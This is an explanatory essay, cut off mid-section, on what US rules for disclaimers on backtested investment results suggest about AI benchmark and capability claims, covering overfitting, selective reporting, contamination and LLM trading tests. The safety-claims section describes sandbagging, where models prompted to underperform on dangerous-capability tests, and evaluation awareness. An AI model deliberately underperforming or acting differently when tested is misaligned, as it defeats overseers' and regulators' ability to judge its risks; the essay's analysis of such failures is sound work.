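# What mandated disclaimers on backtested financial results teach about AI capability claims

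## Backtests, benchmark scores and the claims built on them

A backtest applies an investment strategy to past data to calculate what it would have earned. Fund managers and investment advisers use backtests to choose between strategies, and some show the results to prospective clients. US regulators have long restricted such advertising because a client can easily mistake a simulated return for money that somebody made.

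AI developers also advertise with test results. They run a model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the share of tasks the model completed correctly. In both fields, the seller usually runs the test under conditions it chooses, while the buyer wants to know how the product will perform after purchase. The question is which of the finance rules could also govern claims about AI models, which could not, and why.

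### A simple backtest

Suppose an investor checks the price of a stock fund at the end of each month, holds the fund for the next month if the price is higher than it was three months earlier, and otherwise holds cash. Suppose the fund's month-end prices from January to June were 100, 103, 101, 105, 110 and 104. April's price of 105 was higher than January's 100, so the investor would have held the fund through May and gained 4.8%. May's price of 110 was higher than February's 103, so the investor would have held the fund through June and lost 5.5%. Over the two months, $100 would have become about $99. A real backtest repeats this arithmetic over many years of prices.

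A strategy can earn a high return just by taking large risks, so analysts often also report a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the variability of that return. Suppose a strategy returned 12%, −4%, 15%, 9% and 3% in five successive years, while cash paid 2% a year. The returns above cash are 10, −6, 13, 7 and 1 percentage points. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is about 7.6, so the Sharpe ratio is about 0.66.

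No investor earned the returns that a backtest reports. The calculation assumes that the investor could have traded at the recorded prices, and it leaves out fees and trading costs unless the analyst subtracts them. Regulators use the term "hypothetical performance" for results that no actual portfolio achieved, including backtests, model portfolios, targets and projections. A live result is what the strategy did in actual use after its designer had fixed the rules.

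Designers can get closer to a live result with an out-of-sample test. They build the strategy on, say, the years up to 2015, then test it on data from 2016 to 2020, which they held back. Even an honest test can fail to predict the future. In *Taking AI Out of the Vacuum*, a short Chicago Booth business school article, Etchepare notes that a market signal decays once enough traders know about it, because prices then adjust faster and the opportunity shrinks.

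### How a benchmark score comes about

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies of benchmark flaws. It defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability, and that a research community typically adopts as a shared way to compare models.

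A benchmark might consist of 200 multiple-choice science questions with an answer key. An evaluator writes a prompt that adds instructions to each question, then decides whether the model may use tools such as a calculator or a web search, how many attempts it gets and how to combine them. Software called a harness sends the prompts to the model and picks the answers out of the replies. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, marks each answer right or wrong, and 150 right answers give a score of 75%.

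Each of these choices can change the percentage. A model with an even chance of answering any question correctly will score about 50% if the evaluator counts a single attempt, and about 94% if the evaluator counts a question as solved when any of four independent attempts succeeds.

IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found conflicting scores for one LLaMA model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses. The 2026 essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* tracks how the leading developers' methods changed between releases. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 answers for its model o1 and over 8 for its successor o3, then apparently dropped voting and added tools. On one coding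 benchmark, OpenAI and Anthropic at times left out different numbers of tasks. People still compare these scores as evidence of progress.

### Overfitting, selective reporting and contamination

The three-month interval in the trading rule above is arbitrary. An analyst could try every interval from one month to twenty-four and find that seven works best, only because a seven-month comparison happened to put the investor in cash just before one crash. Choosing seven months for that reason would be overfitting, which means fitting a rule to accidents of the test data, so that the result does not repeat elsewhere. Eriksson and colleagues describe much the same fault in a medical image classifier. It detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy, but most of the positive X-rays showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition, and the classifier was detecting the tube. When researchers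 removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

A test can remain useful despite heavy use. The image-recognition benchmark ImageNet supported real improvements in models through nearly a decade of intense competition, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*.

Selective reporting means running many tests and publishing only the favourable ones. Suppose a firm backtests twenty worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, and a client who sees only the winner cannot know about the other nineteen.

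The same thing happens when a developer scores several private versions of a model and publishes the best score. If ten versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of one percentage point, the best score will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this inflation. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

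In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how much this correlation reduces the margin a developer needs over a rival. In their illustrative cases, a developer who picks the best of 27 related versions needs the same margin as one who picks the best of 5 to 19 unrelated versions. An outsider cannot calculate the exact correction because only the developer knows how many versions there were and how closely their scores moved together. Many published margins are too small for the correction to matter. In 391 of 394 cases on the public Open LLM Leaderboard where one model ranked just above another, the higher model's lead lacked statistical support even before Yang and Chen allowed for selection.

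Developers can be selective about their rivals' scores as well. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its comparison table used the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that many readers took the table as a comparison with the version of GPT-4 in use at the time.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. The model regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021 but none added later, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU's law questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to their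 subject indirectly.

Backtests have a similar leak when a decision uses later information, such as when a simulated investor buys at the morning price based on that evening's closing price. *When Alpha Disappears* (2026) presents a benchmark that shows how particular leaks of this kind inflate backtest results.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, capture such faults in a single equation. They write a model's score as

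$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

where $q$ is the quality that the public cares about and cannot observe, $\xi$ is systematic bias, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $B$ is the validity of the benchmark. Contamination and tuning to the test enter through $\xi$. Repeating the test averages out some of the noise but leaves $\xi$ where it was, so a developer can publish a very precise score that is wrong. $B$ also tends to fall with time, because a question that every leading model answers correctly no longer separates them.

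### The score, the capability and the prediction

Official guidance has so far concentrated on how to produce a score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a voluntary draft in January 2026 that covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. A practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results. Yet most advertising depends on interpreting results, and it usually involves three statements that sellers and readers treat as one.

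| | Investment strategy | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The strategy would have returned 9% a year on these past prices. | The model answered 75% of these science questions correctly. |
| Capability | The strategy exploits a real pattern in the market. | The model can reason about science at graduate level. |
| Prediction | A client's money will grow by about 9% a year. | The model will do reliable work in a laboratory. |

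*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) explains why a benchmark score supports some claims better than others. Its example is a model that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could conclude that the model can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The paper calls textbook accuracy a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract quality that an evaluator can measure only through proxies, so the claim about it needs far more evidence. That claim may still be true, but Olympiad accuracy alone does not establish it.

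They borrow five kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Content validity means that the tasks cover the subject of the claim, and criterion validity means that the score agrees with or predicts an accepted outside standard. Construct validity means that the tasks measure the intended ability and not something else, such as memory. External validity means that the result holds in other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, reduces the procedure to checking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match.

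Even generalising from one set of questions to others of the same type requires assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there must be enough items. Contamination breaks the first condition, and in finance a change in market behaviour breaks the second. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to Executive Gov, NIST says the two may differ and require different calculations.

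Researchers disagree about how much benchmark results can show. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that results on safety benchmarks do not indicate how a model will perform after deployment, and that regulation based on them therefore cannot prevent harm. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that an imperfect test can still support a narrow claim. Their position fits the finance case better, since a backtest is good evidence of how a rule would have performed on certain past prices. Financial predictions are also easier to check. A client can eventually compare the promised 9% with an account statement, but there is no single figure for checking a claim of "graduate-level reasoning".

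### Safety claims and the low score

The examples so far concern capability claims, which are a developer's statements about what a model can do. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model will not, or cannot, do something harmful, such as help someone build a weapon. A buyer relying on a capability claim should worry that the score is too high, but when the claim is that a model cannot do harm, the dangerous error is a score that is too low.

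A low score is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will most likely see a failure and may report that the model lacks the ability. But a user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success, and better prompts or tools could raise that chance.

Low scores can be deliberate, a practice known as sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their performance on harmless ones. Developers may have a motive for this, because the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as a way to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk and so carry heavier duties. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers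 call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. An adviser selling a strategy has little reason to understate a backtest's results, and rules against exaggeration don't address this problem.

### The kinds of rule available

The mildest measure a regulator can take when it distrusts a number in an advertisement is to require a disclaimer, often in fixed words, such as "past performance does not guarantee future results." A required explanation makes the seller show how it reached the number, including assumptions, costs and perhaps how many versions it tried. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* argues for a similar duty on contamination. Esposito and Zhang observe that there is a limit to how much a developer can usefully explain about a benchmark, because publishing the procedure helps people judge a score, but publishing the questions lets them enter future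 training data. An audience condition allows the seller to show a result only to people equipped to judge it, and a ban keeps the result out of advertising altogether.

Other rules, such as substantiation and record-keeping, apply before anyone reads the advertisement. Substantiation is the duty to hold adequate evidence for a claim before making it. Katten's *NAD signals increased scrutiny of AI advertising claims*, a law firm's note on the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, says that this duty already covers claims about AI and that users' impressions alone are unlikely to satisfy it. Record-keeping makes the evidence available for later inspection. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) recommends that investment advisers keep records, made at the time, that support the assumptions behind any hypothetical performance. Records matter most when a seller reports results selectively.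 If the seller never mentions nineteen failed strategies, readers can't correct for them, but an inspector can count them in the files.

### Earlier comparisons

A limited search found no detailed discussion of the backtest rules as a model for governing AI claims. Etchepare comes closest, comparing backtests with AI benchmarks and warning that neither guarantees reliability in use, but the article is brief and does not discuss advertising law. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) discusses the biases of backtests and benchmarks together, for language models that do financial work. One is survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed.

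Other writers have drawn on different parts of finance. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* likens developers' scores to company accounts before independent audits, and proposes that third parties run the tests. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) expects private firms to optimise their AI against any benchmark tasks that regulators set, and notes that before the 2008 crisis, the capital reported by banks that later failed showed no sign of trouble. Legal scholars have written a good deal about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI to investors. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) surveys that work, which covers securities fraud and corporate disclosure but not benchmark scores.

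## How far live results fall short of backtests

Researchers have measured the gap between backtests and later results by taking strategies with a known completion date and comparing their performance before and after it. The gap is usually large. Its causes are harder to establish because a strategy can underperform for several reasons at once.

### Strategies before and after their backtests

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of out-of-sample results. Differences in backtest Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in out-of-sample Sharpe ratio (R² < 0.025). Backtest volatility, which measures risk by how much returns fluctuate, explained about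 67% of the variation in out-of-sample volatility.

Part of that contrast is statistical. Six months of daily returns measure volatility to within a few percent, but they leave a standard error of about 1.4 on an annual Sharpe ratio, which is larger than most strategies' Sharpe ratios. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and every backtest measured them perfectly, the backtests would still explain only about 11% of the variance in six-month Sharpe ratios. But Wiecki and colleagues found that the shortfall grew with the number of backtests an author had run, which a short later record doesn't explain.

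Professionals' strategies also did worse in live use than in backtests. Investment banks sell "alternative beta" products, which trade by a fixed formula. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez started with a database of about 3,000 of them and kept 215 that had enough data, according to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). The backtests covered 10.7 years on average. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the strategies came from 15 banks and that the live results dated from 2005 to 2015. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use.

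The sample covered five asset classes, and the median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading, according to the abstract in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016). The most complex strategies lost the most, over 30 percentage points more than the simplest. If the banks withdrew their worst products before those had enough data to be included, the true decline was larger. But the live periods overlapped, so a few bad years for this style of investing could have hurt many of the 215 strategies at once.

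Academic research provides a longer record. Finance journals have published many "predictors", company characteristics such as size or recent share price gains that correlate with later stock returns. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2017) covers 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each one, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst.

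The average portfolio returned 0.582% a month during the years the original studies covered. The return was 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower than in that period between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication. The average predictor had 323 months of original data, 56 months between the end of the data and publication, and 156 months afterwards, so these estimates rest on far more evidence than a six-month trial. McLean and Pontiff could reject both the hypothesis that the returns vanished after publication and the hypothesis that they stayed the same.

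### The best of many worthless strategies

Selection alone can produce a gap of this kind. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but the ratio measured over $y$ years will vary around zero with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or about 0.45 over five years. One such strategy has about a 1% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years, but an analyst who tries dozens and keeps the best will often find one that does.

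Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best result an analyst should expect from $N$ independent trials of worthless strategies. In standard errors, it is

$$E[\max] \approx 0.42\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + 0.58\,z\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $z(p)$ is the inverse of the normal distribution, the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. The weight 0.58 is a rounded mathematical constant, the Euler-Mascheroni constant, and 0.42 is one minus it.

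For 45 trials on five years of data, the first term uses $z(1-1/45)$, or $z(0.978)$, which is 2.01. The second uses $z(1-1/122.3)$, or $z(0.992)$, which is 2.40. Their weighted sum is 2.24 standard errors. The standard error over five years is 0.447, so the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is $2.24 \times 0.447$, or about 1.0. Yet the winning strategy's expected Sharpe ratio from then on is zero.

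| Independent trials | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

The first few trials inflate the best result most, and after that, using more years of data helps more than running fewer trials. Bailey and colleagues rearrange the formula to get a minimum backtest length. To keep the expected best result of $N$ worthless trials below a Sharpe ratio of 1, an analyst never needs more than $2\ln N$ years of data. For 45 trials, this upper bound is 7.6 years, while the exact minimum is 5. They call the minimum necessary but not sufficient, since an analyst can overfit a longer backtest too.

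Real trials are rarely independent. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices, then searched for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The winner bought on the eleventh business day of the month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices contained no pattern. A test that treated it as the only rule tried gave a less than 1% chance that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. If all 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would predict a best Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The actual 1.27 is the expected best from about 100 independent trials, because rules that buy on the eleventh and twelfth days make many of the same trades.

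By the formula, luck alone would need roughly 10,000 independent trials to produce the banks' backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.20 over 10.7 years, which is 3.9 standard errors above zero. It seems unlikely that the typical product was worthless and just lucky. A computer can run 10,000 trials quickly, but similar rules overlap so much that their trials count as fewer independent ones. The live median of 0.31 also suggests that many of the strategies had some merit, which selection then exaggerated. Bailey and colleagues suspect the same of backtests that beat the market by a wide margin.

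They also argue that overfitting can make future results worse than those of a random choice. In their simplest simulation, the selected strategies earned nothing afterwards, on average. But when they forced every simulated strategy to have the same return over the whole period, the ones that did best in the first half did worst in the second. This follows from the constraint, because a strategy that earns more than the others in the first half must earn less in the second. They found the same reversal when returns tended to drift back to a long-run level, which happens in some markets. They write that the customary warning about past performance is "too optimistic" in such cases.

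### Correcting for the number of trials

An investor who knows how many strategies an analyst tried can raise the bar accordingly. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine that correction with one for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. Their statistic is

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

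where $SR$ is the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, $T$ is the number of periods, $s$ is the skewness of its returns and $k$ is their kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme returns occur. $\Phi$ is the normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The correction for selection is in $SR_0$, the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would be expected to reach. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the best-of-$N$ formula by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials.

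Suppose the best of 45 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of monthly returns, or 0.433 a month. If the strategies were worthless, their monthly Sharpe ratios would have a standard deviation of about 0.129, so $SR_0$ is $2.24 \times 0.129$, or 0.289. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 86%, which fails the usual 95% test. It drops to about 80% if the strategy has occasional large losses, with a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6. An analyst who ignored the other 44 trials would set $SR_0$ to zero and get 99.9% with normally distributed returns.

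The 86% is the probability that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of only 0.289 a month would have done worse than this one did, not the probability that the strategy works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists that confusion among five common errors, along with failing to adjust for multiple testing. The three were still proposing a new standard for reporting Sharpe ratios in *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (2026), twelve years after the deflated ratio appeared.

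The deflated ratio is hard to use in practice because the analyst must record the returns of every trial, including the failures, and then estimate how many trials were independent, for example by grouping strategies whose returns move together. Bailey and colleagues state that analysts almost never report the number of trials, $N$, and that without it nobody can assess the risk of overfitting. If a seller runs 500 trials but reports only 5, the result will be too favorable even though the formula is sound.

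### Selection, costs and changing markets

The deflated ratio does not account for trading costs. Suppose a strategy earns 6% a year above cash with a volatility of 5%, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. If it replaces its whole portfolio twenty times a year and each replacement costs 0.2%, trading reduces the annual return by four percentage points and the ratio falls to 0.4. That drop is nearly as large as the gap Suhonen and colleagues found, even though it involves no selection. Costs also rise with the amount of money invested, since large orders move prices against the buyer.

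The correction also does not help when a real pattern fades because other investors have begun to trade on it. In that case the backtest was accurate, and the strategy might have kept working if other investors had not learned of it.

McLean and Pontiff come closest to separating these causes, because they measure returns both between the end of the original data and publication, and after publication. If a predictor was only a statistical accident, its returns should collapse as soon as the original data ends. If investors learn from the study, the returns should fall after publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper limit on the effect of selection and other statistical biases, because some traders probably knew of the result by then. The remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication.

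Their other evidence fits that account. After publication, trading volume in the affected stocks rose, and so did bets against the stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns fell less where the stocks were hard to trade, which would make the pattern most expensive to exploit. Trading costs cannot explain the decline, because the portfolio returns exclude them in all three periods. After those costs, an investor would have earned less than 0.582% a month even before the decline.

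The split applies only loosely to commercial products, because journals demand statistical evidence and publish the method, whereas a bank can test thousands of variations in private. Suhonen and colleagues' finding that more complex strategies declined more suggests overfitting, since each additional setting multiplies the number of possible trials. But complex strategies may also trade more often or depend on more conditions staying the same, and comparing Sharpe ratios before and after launch cannot distinguish these explanations. The Quantopian evidence is somewhat easier to interpret. Few outsiders could have copied an unpublished algorithm, and the shortfall grew with the number of backtests its author ran, so selection is the most natural explanation.

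### Language models as traders

One reason the US Securities and Exchange Commission gives for distrusting backtests is hindsight, which normally comes from the strategy's designer. When a large language model makes the trades, hindsight can also come from the model's training data. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this "parametric look-ahead bias". The training data for a 2024 model may include how stocks moved between 2018 and 2020, so a backtest on those years partly tests what the model memorized. Unlike an ordinary data leak, this bias remains even if the researcher supplies only the prices and news available on each simulated day.

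In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading systems, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the systems' results in the second and third quarters of 2021 with those in the second half of 2024, because the market had gained a similar amount in each period (13.8% and 13.4%). In the 2024 period, after the training cutoff, the five systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

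Two half-year periods can differ in many ways besides the size of the market's gain, and five systems built on one model are not five independent tests. The researchers got more direct evidence by asking GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 about stock prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of particular events. They also altered the news, prices and indicators that the trading systems received, and between 69% and 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with a model repeating memorised history, but also with one that simply favours famous technology companies.

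Some reported successes were fragile even when retested over the same period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier papers typically tested a handful of well-known stocks for a few months, and that one used three stocks over three months. The team reran a system called FinMem on four stocks over the period its creators had used, October 2022 to April 2023, with realistic commissions.

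| Stock | Sharpe ratio FinMem's creators reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buying and holding the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | −0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 | −0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Some of the difference may come from fees and settings that the earlier papers left out, but a result that depends so heavily on such details is weak evidence of skill.

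Li, Kim and colleagues then built FINSABER, a testing framework that covers 2004 to 2024, chooses stocks by fixed rules and includes companies that later left the market. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for a system called FinAgent and −0.25 for one called FinMem. In one test, on stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned a higher annual return than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%), but it took so much risk that its Sharpe ratio was lower (0.10 against 0.38). The researchers also tested alpha, the part of a return that exposure to the market does not explain, for two stock selections, and neither system's alpha was statistically significant in either.

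The underlying models' training data probably covered much of this period, which should have helped them, but they still did worse than an investor who buys and holds. This is consistent with *Profit Mirage*, since memory can inflate a system's backtest without raising its returns above those of buying and holding. Both studies used GPT-4o or its smaller version, and far stronger models have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would trade. Memory can still inflate the backtest of any model whose training data covers the test period.

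Researchers have tried several ways to remove look-ahead. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, describes tests that hide company names and dates from the model. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents models trained from scratch on text up to a fixed year. In its tests, look-ahead significantly inflated the measured predictive performance of the stronger model families, but not that of a weak one. Li, Wang and Ma adjust a model's output to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes. Across eleven models, this raised the correlation between rankings on the remembered period and rankings after the cutoff from 0.78 to 0.85. The uncorrected correlation was already fairly high, which suggests that a backtest with look-ahead can rank models tolerably well while exaggerating what all of them would earn.

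A model with no memory of the period can still profit from an ordinary data leak. If a company announces its results after the market closes, a backtest that matches news to prices by calendar date will let the model trade on those results at that day's closing price. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), trades earned an average of 1.03% each when the test matched news by date, but lost 0.08% when it used the time of publication.

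Live tests avoid both leaks because the outcomes have not happened yet when the model trades. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which has models trade on live prices and news, reports a mismatch between models' conventional benchmark scores and their trading results. *StockBench* (2025), which uses market data from outside the models' training, reports that doing well on financial questions doesn't necessarily mean trading well. But live results accumulate only one trading day at a time, and a three-month test leaves a standard error of 2 on an annual Sharpe ratio. An investor would need about four years of results to distinguish a true Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0 at two standard errors, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

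## The prescribed warning and whether investors heed it

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has required a fixed warning on simulated results since 1981. Rule 4.41(b) covers commodity trading advisors, who sell advice on trading futures, and commodity pool operators, who run funds that trade futures. Nobody may present either group's simulated or hypothetical performance without the CFTC's warning or an approved alternative.

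In August 1980, the CFTC proposed prohibiting such results altogether (Federal Register, 2007). After reading the public comments, it adopted a milder rule in May 1981. The rule covers speech as well as print, and it also applies to advisors who are exempt from registering with the CFTC.

### What the seller must state

The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commodity Pool Operators and Commodity Trading Advisors* (2026), has five sentences and about 100 words. In it, the seller states that the results are simulated or hypothetical, have "certain inherent limitations," and do not represent actual trading. The seller also warns that, because nobody executed the trades, the results may have "under-or over-compensated" for market factors such as a lack of liquidity, meaning too few buyers and sellers to trade at the recorded price. Finally, the seller discloses that people design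 such trading programs "with the benefit of hindsight" and makes no representation that any account will, or is likely to, achieve similar profits or losses.

The second sentence gives the fact that customers most need. The third is weaker than the evidence because it allows for errors in either direction, whereas the bank products that Suhonen and colleagues studied typically did much worse in live use than in backtests. The fourth mentions hindsight but does not require the seller to disclose how many versions of the strategy it tried. The wording is the same for every seller, so the best of 10,000 backtests carries the same warning as a backtest run only once.

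When the CFTC adopted the rule, it also listed advertisements it would treat as prohibited, including those that mention only successful trades when the advisor had recommended or executed unsuccessful ones in the same period. The list was not exhaustive, but a discarded backtest doesn't fit that description, because nobody recommended or executed its trades.

### Where the statement must appear

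The original rule required a seller to display the statement prominently. An amendment that took effect on 26 March 2007 also required it to be "in immediate proximity" to the simulated results, and extended the rule to electronic media. When a commenter asked the CFTC to define that phrase, the agency declined to give a precise definition. Its test is whether someone looking at the results would clearly see that the statement refers to them. A statement on the cover page fails this test. If the results run over several pages, the statement must appear on enough of them to leave no doubt.

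The CFTC pointed to two earlier court cases as guidance on where to place the prescribed warning. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), the warning was on a different page from the results. In *CFTC v. Heffernan* (2003), it was on a web page but not in the original advertisement. Placement also matters in a trading advisor's formal disclosure document, where hypothetical results must come last.

Two commenters wanted an exception for advertisements aimed only at "qualified eligible persons." This category includes various finance professionals, and other investors who, under the present rules, own at least $4 million in securities or meet a similar test. The CFTC refused. It accepted that such clients may be better at weighing an investment's risks but doubted that their status alone would help them notice that an unexplained figure was simulated.

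That reply treats the statement mainly as a label, which succeeds if readers can tell a simulated result from a real one, even if they still invest. But the CFTC said in 1981 that the statement was meant to alert customers to the limitations of simulated results. To do that, it has to affect how much weight they give the number.

### The futures association's further conditions

The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, has its own statement. Either version satisfies Rule 4.41, but NFA members must use the NFA's, as the CFTC (2001) explained in a staff letter to one advisor. The NFA's *Proposed Amendments to NFA Compliance Rule 2-29* (2019) sets out Rule 2-29(c), which contains the wording.

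The NFA's statement is nearly twice as long as the CFTC's and more pointed. It warns of "frequently sharp differences" between hypothetical results and those a program later achieves. It also notes that a simulation involves no financial risk, whereas a trader who is losing real money may abandon the program. A member with less than a year of trading experience must add that customers should be "particularly wary" of relying on the figures.

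A separate statement applies when the seller combines the records of several advisors to show what a fund that hired them all would have earned. Someone chose those advisors after seeing their returns, so these combined records "invariably show positive rates of return." Neither body's wording comes closer than this to explaining selection.

The member must also show, next to the hypothetical results, the actual results of all the customer accounts it has directed over the last five years. It must keep the supporting material and demonstrate the basis for its figures if the NFA asks. A supervisor who did not prepare the promotional material must approve it in writing before its first use, unless only one person at the firm is qualified to both prepare and approve it.

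Paragraph (c)(4) goes beyond disclosure by barring a member from advertising hypothetical results for a trading system if the member already has three months of actual results for that system. The National Futures Association exempts material directed exclusively at qualified eligible persons from this ban and from the duty to show actual customer results, but those persons must still receive a warning.

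The bar stops a firm from advertising a ten-year backtest after a disappointing launch. But three months of trading is weak evidence of whether a system works. A worthless system has about a 31% chance of showing an annualized Sharpe ratio above 1 over that period. The customer sees a short real record instead of a long simulated one, and the real record may be just as misleading if the system started with a run of luck. The bar's effect also depends heavily on when an altered system counts as new, because a member with poor early results has a reason to change something and start again.

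### Fund advertisements with and without a warning

Researchers have tested a related warning, "past performance does not guarantee future results," in advertisements for mutual funds, which pool many investors' money to buy stocks and bonds. The SEC requires fund advertisements to convey that message but does not prescribe the exact words. The CFTC prescribes a very similar sentence for actual results in trading advisors' disclosure documents.

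*Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) reports an experiment in which students read fund advertisements, some with no warning and others with a warning displayed more or less prominently. The students then said how likely they were to invest and what return they expected. According to CBS News, those who saw the SEC's warning were just as likely to invest as those who saw none, and expected the same returns. Mercer and colleagues called the warning "completely ineffective."

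The researchers also tested a stronger warning, which told readers not to expect the performance to continue, because funds that have beaten their peers generally do not do so again and strong results are often due to chance. This worked better, although FA Magazine's *Mutual fund ads called misleading* (2010) notes that it did not fully dissuade the students. The researchers thought their experiment probably exaggerated the effect of warnings, since the students had likely read the advertisements more carefully than someone leafing through a magazine would.

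Readers might ignore the standard warning because they do not notice it, do not believe it, or take it to mean something weaker than the regulator intended. *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen, 2021) reports evidence on all three. In the first study, 167 online participants imagined investing a $1,000 tax refund in one of two funds. Both funds had the same average return, but one's returns had risen every quarter and the other's followed no pattern. Participants saw 4, 7 or 11 quarters of results, and about half also saw the standard warning.

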